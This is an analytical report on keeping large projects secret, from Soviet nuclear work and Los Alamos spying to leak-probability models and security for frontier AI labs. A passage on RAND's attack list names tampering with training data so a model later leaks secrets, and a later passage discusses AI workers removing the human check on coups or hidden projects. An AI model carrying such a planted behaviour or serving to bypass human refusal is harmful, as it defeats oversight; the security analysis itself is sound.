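The Americans did know about the research. The National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) includes a 1955 CIA report in which a returned prisoner described a centrifuge project on the Black Sea. One of the Germans there had told him not to expect the centrifuge to be used industrially. In early 1957 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the design, fully briefed American officials in Washington, and later rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. In 1960 an American contractor warned that a small centrifuge plant would be difficult to detect.

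The cooling-off period had probably worked. Zippe could explain how the centrifuge worked, but he had left before the Soviet government put it into large-scale production. As late as 1967, Lowenhaupt wrote in the CIA's classified journal that the centrifuge had never gone into practical use.

Soviet officials decided not to object when Zippe patented the centrifuge design in the West, because a protest would have shown that they were using it. Nikolai Sinev, their chief centrifuge designer in the 1950s, called this "the price of the concealment". Another participant complained that secrecy had done enormous economic damage by stopping the Soviet Union from patenting its own invention abroad.

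### Few people to ask

American intelligence found the sites largely through overhead photography but learned little about the work inside them or the people doing it. Bukharin concludes that long-range technical systems were the best American sources, and blames the gaps on a lack of reliable information from the ground. Lowenhaupt thought analysts could not have understood even the U-2 pictures of the enrichment and uranium plants without information from the returning Germans.

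Most of the useful witnesses were prisoners, soldiers or foreign specialists who had left. They knew where a plant was, or how it had worked some years earlier. Someone still working at Novouralsk could have revealed in one sentence that the plant used centrifuges, but Western intelligence officers had almost no way to meet such a person.

The KGB's historians say it kept out secret agents so well that Western services had to rely on diplomats and visitors, who were few enough for the KGB to watch. The historians had reason to flatter the KGB, but the United States turned to cameras and sensors, which suggests they were right.

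Some people did get information out. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, told the West about a range of nuclear matters until KGB surveillance of British and Canadian diplomats exposed him. In 1967 the KGB reported catching citizens who had contacted foreigners to pass on secrets, including a technician named Malyshev from a secret installation of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Heinz Barwich, a German who had won a Stalin Prize for his enrichment work at Novouralsk, was in touch with the CIA by the early 1960s and defected in 1964.

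The CIA may have had other informants, because it still removes details about them from the reports it declassifies. But if it had a source inside Novouralsk in 1964, that person evidently did not tell the agency about the centrifuges.

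## How the risk of exposure grows with the number of people

The staff at Novouralsk apparently kept the centrifuges secret from the CIA, while at least four people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow. A simple probability model can estimate how quickly the risk of exposure grows as more people learn a secret, but the estimate depends heavily on the chance that any one of them will reveal it, which is very hard to measure.

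### The simplest model

Suppose that *N* people know a secret, that it has to last *T* years, and that each person has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any one year. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If everyone acts independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet throughout is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *NT* times. For small *p* this is very nearly exp(−*NpT*), where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one exposure is therefore:

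1 − exp(−*NpT*)

The product *NpT* is the average number of exposures to expect. While the product is small, the risk is almost equal to it, so doubling the number of people almost doubles the risk. The risk is 63 per cent when the product reaches 1 and 95 per cent when it reaches 3.

*N* has to include former staff, so in a project with turnover like the Manhattan Project's it can be several times the current workforce.

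### Grimes's estimate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated *p* from three American scandals to test whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, could be true. In the first, the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly collected internet users' data under its PRISM programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In the second, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to keep studying them. In the third, the FBI's forensic laboratory kept using unsound tests in criminal cases after one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, objected.

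| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that any leak by an insider, deliberate or accidental, would expose a secret. He left out discovery by outsiders. For each case, he supposed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. That makes *NpT* about 0.69, so for the NSA *p* is roughly 0.69 divided by 180,000, or 3.9 in a million. His own formula differs slightly and gives 4.09 in a million.

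He then applied this lowest rate to the conspiracy theories, to favour the conspirators. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the Moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 per cent in 3.7 years. A climate hoax involving only the 29,000 or so scientists who publish on the subject would have taken about 27 years to reach the same chance of exposure.

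The paper's summary goes further and concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". Grimes's lowest rate does not support this, because 1,000 people would then take more than 700 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. His conclusion makes more sense under the stricter limit he uses elsewhere, a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which a group of 1,257 would reach in ten years.

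If 1,000 people keep a secret for three years, *NpT* is 1,000 × 0.00000409 × 3, or about 0.012, which gives a 1.2 per cent risk of exposure. If *p* is 0.0004 instead, *NpT* is 1.2 and the risk is 70 per cent.

The higher rate is quite possible. Grimes's figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and he acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If 300 people knew, his method gives almost exactly 4 in 10,000.

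### Errors and objections

The paper's mathematics was wrong for groups that change in size. In Grimes's curves for conspiracies whose members gradually die, the chance that the secret had already come out rose for some years and then fell. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment posted on the journal's website within three days of publication, pointed out the mistake and compared it to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation by adding up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

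Even after the correction, Grimes's formula treats the chance of a leak in one year as if it were the average number of leaks, so it never allows more than one a year, however large the group. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used almost the same rate per person but counted in weeks. He found that a secret shared by 887,000 drug company employees would very probably come out within 45 weeks. His 2016 answer for 714,000 such employees was more than three years. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit. The simpler formula above avoids the problem, and for groups of a few thousand the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

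The data are a more serious weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed the number of people in each. The Tuskegee figure is the modern number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, although a much smaller division ran the study. The dates are uncertain too. Grimes counted the FBI case's six years from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Counting from 1932, when the laboratory was founded, would have made *p* about twelve times lower.

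Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people know a particular secret. He suggests that a faked Moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth, about a thousandth of Grimes's figure. That is hard to believe, because the project's engineers had to check one another's work, but the Manhattan Project's compartments show that he is right about institutions in general.

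All three of Grimes's cases also involved conduct that some insiders thought was wrong. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters of complaint before the scandal became public. Staff who believe in the purpose of a wartime weapons project have much less reason to speak out, so these cases may overstate the risk that such a project will be publicly exposed.

### A rate for spying

The known Soviet agents at Los Alamos allow a rough estimate of the chance that a member of staff will spy. The laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 and had a little over 2,500 people when the war ended, about 2.4 years later. If it grew steadily from almost nothing, it averaged 1,250 people, which makes 3,000 staff-years:

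4 agents ÷ 3,000 staff-years ≈ 1.3 in 1,000 per year

No full series of staff numbers is available to check this, but Truslow's population figures put a limit on it. They include builders and families and total roughly 11,000 person-years by August 1945. Dividing by that total gives about 3.6 per 10,000 person-years, which is probably too low for the staff because the total includes children, few of whom were in a position to spy.

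The rate in the rest of the Manhattan Project was nearly 90 times lower than at Los Alamos. Wellerstein's replacement rate of 17 per cent a month implies that people stayed for about six months on average, so his total of 485,000 workers comes to roughly 200,000 staff-years, allowing for those who had not yet left. Three agents are known to have worked outside Los Alamos, or about 1.5 per 100,000 staff-years.

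The table applies each rate to a secret that must last three years. The last column gives the largest group for which the risk stays below 5 per cent.

| Rate used | *p* per year | Risk with 200 people | Risk with 1,000 people | Largest group for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure, Grimes's lowest | 4.09 in a million | 0.2% | 1.2% | about 4,200 |
| Public exposure, Grimes's highest | 2.45 in 10,000 | 14% | 52% | about 70 |
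| Spying, Manhattan Project outside Los Alamos | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 4% | about 1,100 |
| Spying, Los Alamos | 1.3 in 1,000 | 55% | 98% | about 13 |

The Los Alamos rate may be too low, because it counts only the agents historians have found. Before 2019 the public knew of three, and the discovery of Oscar Seborer raised the rate by a third. The rate is also uncertain because it rests on only four cases. Even if there were no others, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of this estimate to two and a half times it.

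In other ways the rate may be too high for a different project. The Soviet Union was an American ally, and several of the spies were communists who wanted to help it. A country that the staff regarded as an enemy would probably attract fewer volunteers, though it could still offer money or make threats. Klaus Fuchs was already a spy when he reached Los Alamos, so at most three people began spying there. The laboratory also took in much of its staff in a hurry, and slower hiring might have kept some agents out. The Army detachment that supplied Seborer and David Greenglass was founded in October 1943 and had 1,823 men two years later.

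### People at the centre

The value of *p* was different at Los Alamos than in the rest of the project, so a better calculation gives each group its own rate and adds up the expected number of agents. In the earlier example of a compartmentalized project, 211 of 5,000 employees could reveal the whole project. At the Los Alamos rate, those 211 would produce 0.84 agents in three years. The other 4,789, at the rate for the rest of the Manhattan Project, would produce 0.22. Each scientist therefore adds far more to the risk of spying than each builder does, and employing fewer builders would do little to reduce it.

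The rate partly depends on how much a foreign service wants what someone knows, so the difference does not mean that scientists are 90 times less loyal than builders. Moscow wanted bomb designs, and its officers tried hardest to reach the people who had them. American investigators later looked hardest for spies among those same people. The rate would probably rise if a project became more important to its rivals, even if the staff stayed the same.

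### When people influence one another

The model treats each person's decision as separate, but Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* gives two reasons why it may not be. In an organisation with a hierarchy, some members can threaten others into silence. People who have kept a secret for years are also more likely to go on keeping it.

A long silence lowers the estimated risk of exposure. Suppose a manager of 1,000 people thinks *p* is equally likely to be 4 in a million or 4 in 10,000. The risk over the first three years is the average of 1.2 and 70 per cent, or about 36 per cent. If nothing comes out in that time, the lower rate becomes much more likely, and the estimated risk for the next three years falls to about 17 per cent, even though the staff behave as they did before.

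Friends and relatives can also draw one another into spying. Julius Rosenberg recruited both David Greenglass and Russell McNutt. If a project has one spy on average, its chance of having at least one is 63 per cent when spies act alone but only 39 per cent when they always come in pairs, because an average of one spy is then an average of half a pair. But a pair does more harm than a lone spy, since the second agent can confirm what the first reports, as Theodore Hall's information on implosion confirmed Fuchs's.

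Shared grievances also make it unlikely that people decide independently whether to talk. A scandal, a pay cut or an unpopular decision by the leadership could make everyone more willing to talk at once. So could the end of a war, when secrecy no longer seems to protect anyone. Punishment makes people less willing to talk, and it was far harsher in the Soviet closed cities than on the Manhattan Project, so an estimate of *p* from one may be badly wrong for the other.

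### Leaks that expose nothing

Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret fits the Manhattan Project very badly. Its security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks over roughly 200,000 staff-years. That is at least 7 leaks per 1,000 staff per year, nearly two thousand times Grimes's lowest rate. If one leak had been enough, the project would have been exposed about half a day after the count began. Robbins thinks Grimes's rate is absurdly low for people who gossip, but the rate is meant to describe disclosures that end a secret, which are much rarer than gossip.

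The NSA's surveillance had leaked before Snowden. Hagen writes that Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed information about the surveillance. Newspapers reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but the government did not have to acknowledge the program. Snowden, a contractor, brought documents that proved it existed. Insiders had also tried to expose the Tuskegee study early on, when Public Health Service employees and other Black professionals sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers, without result.

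Snowden's case therefore shows how much one person can reveal, but it is weak evidence for any particular value of *p*. His disclosure depended on access to a large store of files and on his willingness to give up his career and his country. An agency could reduce that risk by limiting what each person can copy, without reducing its staff. Grimes's headcount covers NSA staff, so it may not have included contractors like Snowden.

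A foreign intelligence service needs less evidence than a newspaper does, because it doesn't have to convince the public and can compare an agent's report with other reports and test the technical details in a laboratory. It also has good reason to hide its success, so the project's managers may still believe the secret is safe, as happened at Los Alamos.

### Bletchley Park and the missing secrets

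Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, is the best-known case of a large group keeping a secret. Roughly 9,000 people worked there near the end of the war. The British public learned what they had done only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. A few accounts of Polish and French work on Enigma, the German cipher machine, had already appeared abroad.

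Nine thousand people keeping quiet for 29 years amounts to about 260,000 person-years, ignoring deaths. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of no exposure in that time is about one in three, so Bletchley Park is consistent with his estimate. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, we would expect about 100 exposures. If *p* had been higher than about 1 in 90,000, the chance of no exposure would have been less than 5 per cent.

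But most of the staff knew only their own small part of the work. If 1,000 of them understood enough to expose the whole, the same reasoning shows only that *p* was below about 1 in 10,000. The staff also had unusually good reasons to keep quiet, since they were proud of the work, it had helped to win the war, and the Official Secrets Act made disclosure a crime.

People cite Bletchley Park because its secret lasted so long, and Grimes chose his cases because their secrets came out, so neither is a fair sample. Suppose ten agencies each keep a similar secret for six years, and one secret comes out at the end. The true rate is one exposure in 60 agency-years. Grimes's method, applied only to the agency that failed, would give a rate seven times too high. Nobody can properly correct for this bias, because no list includes the secrets that are still safe.

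Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased in this way, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. That may be true of PRISM, where he could have overstated the number of people a hundredfold. Ross also doubts that anyone could measure *p* directly. Experimenters would have to threaten their subjects with ruin for talking, which no ethics board would allow.

Soviet intelligence learned of Bletchley Park's work some thirty years before the British public did. John Cairncross, the Soviet agent who had passed on the Maud Report, worked there in 1942 and 1943 and gave the Soviets decrypted German messages.

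## How many people a frontier AI effort needs

The staff of AI companies are easier to count than those of secret projects because some companies publish their numbers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Ward (2026), in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, takes this figure from the filing the company made before selling shares to the public. That is about twice the staff of Los Alamos at the end of the war and about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

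Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82 per cent of its staff 21 months later had joined after that date. Los Alamos hired similarly quickly.

A secret effort would probably need fewer people than Anthropic employs, because it would have no customers and could do without sales and support staff. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

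Much smaller organisations have trained leading models. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. A month later it released GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its report on V3, which came close to the best American models when it was released in December 2024.

Lists of contributors are a rough guide to team size because each company decides whom to credit. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models names more than 3,000 people, about fifteen times as many as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's list includes data annotators and business staff, so fewer than 200 people did the research and engineering. The GPT-4 and V3 examples are also old. Companies now use far more computing power, and a team of 200 might not keep up unless AI systems did some of the work.

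### Who knows the recipe

To train a model, engineers collect and clean enormous amounts of text and code. They then run a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The training software gradually changes the numbers so that the network predicts the data better. In later stages, it rewards the network for completing tasks correctly. The final numbers are called the model weights.

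The training recipe is everything the staff have to decide, such as which data to use, how to design the network and which tasks to reward. Good recipes depend on algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes models better or cheaper to train. The table gives a judgement of what each group in a typical company knows.

| Group | What they usually know | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researchers | Most of the recipe and the latest results | Purpose, progress and content |
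| Other researchers and engineers | Their own part of the recipe, and often how training is going | Progress and some content; also the weights, if they can copy them |
| Data workers and contractors | The examples they write or grade | Which abilities the company is trying to improve |
| Sales, legal and office staff | Products, plans and colleagues' names | Existence, purpose and who works there |
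| Builders and suppliers | Buildings, chips and electricity | Existence, location and scale |

No company publishes the number of people in the first row. If DeepSeek's list is a fair guide, the first two rows together could total fewer than 200 people at a small company.

The last row includes many more people, most of whom work for other organizations. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on staff. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Google's share is about $121 billion. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which also supplies computing, could receive up to $120.5 billion by the end of 2029.

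The Manhattan Project likewise spent far more on factories than on Los Alamos. A supplier's employees could learn that a customer wanted an extraordinary number of chips without learning how that customer trained its models. A government could build its own data centres instead of renting them, but it would have to find people to build them.

### The people an effort could hire

The pool of people who could staff a secret effort is larger than the staff of any one effort. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

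Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, but the number depends on whom he includes. It ranges from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. Very few people in the largest group could improve a frontier model.

If the true number is 20,000, a project that hired 200 would employ one in a hundred of them. A foreign intelligence service could list all 20,000, which it could not have done for the half a million people who worked on the Manhattan Project, most of them in ordinary trades.

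Researchers can try many ideas without much equipment. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips can supply. A small group in an ordinary office could therefore develop some of the methods for building a frontier model. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need a big cluster of chips and engineers who knew how to run it.

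A ban could make these people harder to recruit. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce worldwide effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A government that broke the ban could promise its own scientists immunity from prosecution, so its project might lose fewer recruits than a private one.

### How visible they are

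Many AI researchers are easy to identify because they sign papers, speak at conferences and list their employers on professional networking sites. DeepSeek's V3 report marks the contributors who had left the company, and a foreign recruiter might want to approach them first.

Journalists follow the companies' leaders closely. Pasricha published a chart of Anthropic's leaders in 2023, when the company had only 300 employees. Even a declined job offer can become public. When METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's research in 2026, it disclosed that one of its own team members had turned down a job at the company.

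The leaders of a secret effort could tell their staff to stop publishing and delete their profiles, but old papers and archived pages would remain. Today a computer program could search for the kind of silence that Flyorov noticed among nuclear physicists. One researcher's silence would mean little, since people change jobs, fall ill and lose interest in publishing, but it would be much harder to explain why fifty specialists in training large models went quiet in the same few months.

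Anthropic's growth suggests that a project could avoid much of this by hiring unknown people, since many of its recent recruits can't have been well-known AI researchers before they joined Anthropic. A few experts could train physicists and programmers straight from university, but the experts would still be conspicuous, and the project would lose time while the recruits learned.

### Chinese travel limits

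The Soviet Union protected its nuclear scientists by taking away their passports. China has reportedly placed milder travel restrictions on people working in AI. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely abroad because the company's owner was holding their passports.

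Such limits make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit a researcher at a conference, or for the researcher to defect, as Vladimir Pasechnik did in Paris. But DeepSeek's existence and purpose were already public, so the limits could keep only its progress and technical details secret.

Outsiders can also use travel limits to work out whom a government considers important. If a regular speaker at foreign conferences cancels every trip while colleagues keep travelling, outsiders have reason to look into that person's work. A rule for the whole field would give away less about individuals, but it would stop thousands of people doing ordinary research from meeting colleagues abroad.

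### How far automation has gone

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so an effort could employ fewer people. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the measurement combines scores on many benchmarks into one index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

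METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how many staff AI could replace. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a company willing to go at its old pace could manage with about 56 per cent of its researchers (1 ÷ 1.8).

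The company could need even fewer researchers, because each extra one usually adds less than the one before. If progress rises only with the square root of their number, the company could keep its old pace with about 31 per cent of them. A team of 1,000 would shrink to 560 if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, and to 310 under the square-root assumption. Both are still far more than a few dozen.

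Anthropic has used the extra speed to make faster progress, and has kept hiring. A company that competes openly has little reason to do otherwise. A secret effort might accept slower progress in exchange for a smaller staff, but only if it could tolerate falling behind its rivals.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. The benchmark scores may overstate AI's research ability because they come from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

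The parts of the job that AI can't do limit how far a team can shrink. Thomas Kwa, whose assumptions some of his colleagues at METR dispute, has analysed how much a rise in Anthropic's output of code speeds up its research. In the extreme case, research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If each takes half of a team's time, even instant coding can only double the team's output, because the other work still takes as long as before. More generally, if AI does a share *s* of the work at no cost in human time, each person can produce this many times as much:

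1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

For 30 people to replace 1,000, each would have to produce about 33 times as much, so AI would have to do 97 per cent of the work. If it did 90 per cent, the team would still need 100 people. Keeping a project tiny therefore depends most on automating the last few per cent of the work, which probably includes the hardest decisions, such as which experiments should get the most computing power.

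Progress towards that point could be quick. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Eight days later it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

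Extrapolating a trend is a weak method when the last steps may be the hardest, but cautious forecasts have also done poorly lately. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### If a few dozen people were enough

Suppose that 30 people could direct AI systems that did everything else. At the rate of spying known from Los Alamos, the chance of at least one spy among them over three years would be about 11 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for 200 people. The project could also investigate each of the 30 for months and pay them enough to stay.

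The lower number probably makes the project look safer than it would be. Each of the 30 would know nearly everything, so compartments would help little, and a rival intelligence service could concentrate on very few targets. The rate of spying per person might then be much higher than at Los Alamos.

A small staff would also remove a check on the people in charge. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that coup leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI workers would remove that need. Some of those people can refuse or warn others. In a secret AI effort, AI workers could replace the engineers who might object to the project and expose it.

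As Scher points out, AI workers are also easy to copy and much harder for outsiders to detect than human researchers. They don't attend conferences, change employers or need houses in a closed city. But they need chips and electricity, so automation would do little to reduce the number of builders and suppliers.

Automation also could not reduce the number of people who already know about the project. If it started with 1,000 researchers and kept 30, the other 970 would still remember what they had worked on, and would have to find new jobs.

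## Secrecy inside AI companies today

AI companies mainly try to protect the technical content of their work and their progress on unreleased models. They don't hide their existence or purpose. The technical content includes both model weights and algorithmic insights, and a company that guards one well may still lose the other.

### Weights and insights

A large model's weights are computer files that can run to terabytes, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. But a company can keep the files on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves. If a server sends out no more than one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice.

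Algorithmic insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, an idea behind modern language models. It could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting data transfer speeds would not prevent such a leak. The Manhattan Project had a similar problem with implosion.

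Someone who steals a model's weights gets one working model immediately, while someone who steals an insight can use it in every later model they train, if they have the chips, data and engineers. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. The advantage would last only until the rival would have found the same methods itself.

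### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The 2026 report extends them to insights. Its researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts rated which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find gaps and searched the literature for past thefts.

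The levels are therefore based more on judgement than on measurement. Four of the experts were security engineers and four were security leaders, but only one specialised in AI research. A group like this is probably better at spotting weaknesses than at predicting how the remedies would affect a research team.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, from exploiting old software to bribery, seduction and armed break-ins. They took 38 from the earlier report and added six:

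- tampering with training data so that a model later gives away secrets
- getting information from former employees
- drawing secrets out of people in friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

A Soviet intelligence officer of the 1940s would have recognised all of these except the first. The experts worried most about attacks that work through people. They thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

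AI tools create a newer problem. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret method to an engineer on another team, even if the engineer did not ask for it.

### Five levels of compartments

Each of RAND's levels should stop an attacker with a certain amount of money, time and skill, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How compartments work |
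|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | There are none |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Compartments have code names, access lists and logged transfers |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and $10 million | Each compartment also has its own encryption keys |
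| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years and $1 billion | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

The report calls compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights. A company can limit how many people know each idea and how many know all of them. It can't protect its few most valuable ideas just by locking them up, because these may also be the easiest to pass on.

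An appendix shows how this would work for Dr. Chen, an imaginary researcher who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how the choice of data affects it. In a company with no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe.

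At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and the leader sends a summary of how the recipe depends on the data. At level 3, the two teams have the code names SUMMIT and ALPINE. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before.

At level 4, two ALPINE employees must approve the request. Her copy carries a unique hidden mark so investigators can trace it if it leaks, and her computer restricts where she can save any document that draws on it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content. Two researchers prepare an answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people together carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

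This is close to the agreement Groves drew up in 1943 for exchanges between Los Alamos and Chicago, and it has the same weakness. From level 2 upwards, someone else decides what Dr. Chen needs to know, and the example assumes that this person judges correctly. The Army misjudged what staff needed to know at Oak Ridge when it kept the physics of enriched uranium from the plant's workers. A summary of a training recipe could easily omit a detail that matters only for a kind of data its writer has never used.

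Compartments also do little to guard against the people inside ALPINE, who know the recipe because they wrote it. Klaus Fuchs was in the same position with the implosion bomb. The higher levels rely on controlling how these people live and travel.

### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies may already meet levels 1 and 2, and that level 3 is within reach of an ordinary company that takes security seriously. Levels 4 and 5 would change how people work. At level 4, employees with access to insights need approval for foreign travel, and those who know the most sensitive insights must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They may work remotely only from approved offices. Reviewers check what they publish, guards may search their bags when they leave, and a surveillance programme looks for unusual patterns in their travel,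 meetings and messages.

Level 4 also requires people in the most trusted jobs to take holidays, because whoever covers for them may notice something wrong. Soviet managers paid workers extra to spend their holidays inside the closed city. The managers seem to have worried more about whom workers might meet outside than about what they might be hiding at work.

At level 5, nobody works on insights from home, and staff may have to live on or beside the site. They need a government clearance or equivalent, and those in the most sensitive compartments may be barred from joining any other. Managers can forbid some trips. A company would probably need government help with the vetting, and secure buildings could take years to finish, so it could not move to level 5 quickly after discovering a spy.

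The experts agreed that these measures would be expensive and would slow research, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity also questioned whether soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence work considered them essential.

### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI compartmentalizes its work by limiting employees to the projects they have clearance for, a practice known as "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on a Financial Times report. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes restrictions on sharing code, data and conversation between teams.

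OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company vetted staff more thoroughly. It began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

Tents sound roughly like RAND's level 3, since they have code names and access lists. They would not have prevented the distillation OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, in which a model is trained to imitate another model's answers, because anyone who can pose as a customer can collect those answers. Tents are better suited to stopping an employee in one team from learning another team's methods.

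Anthropic also withholds technical information from outsiders, as its redactions from METR's report show.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined the company in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account. The material covered the chips, data centres and software Google uses to train large models. He began taking it while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him.

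Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after he started. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and each carries up to ten years in prison.

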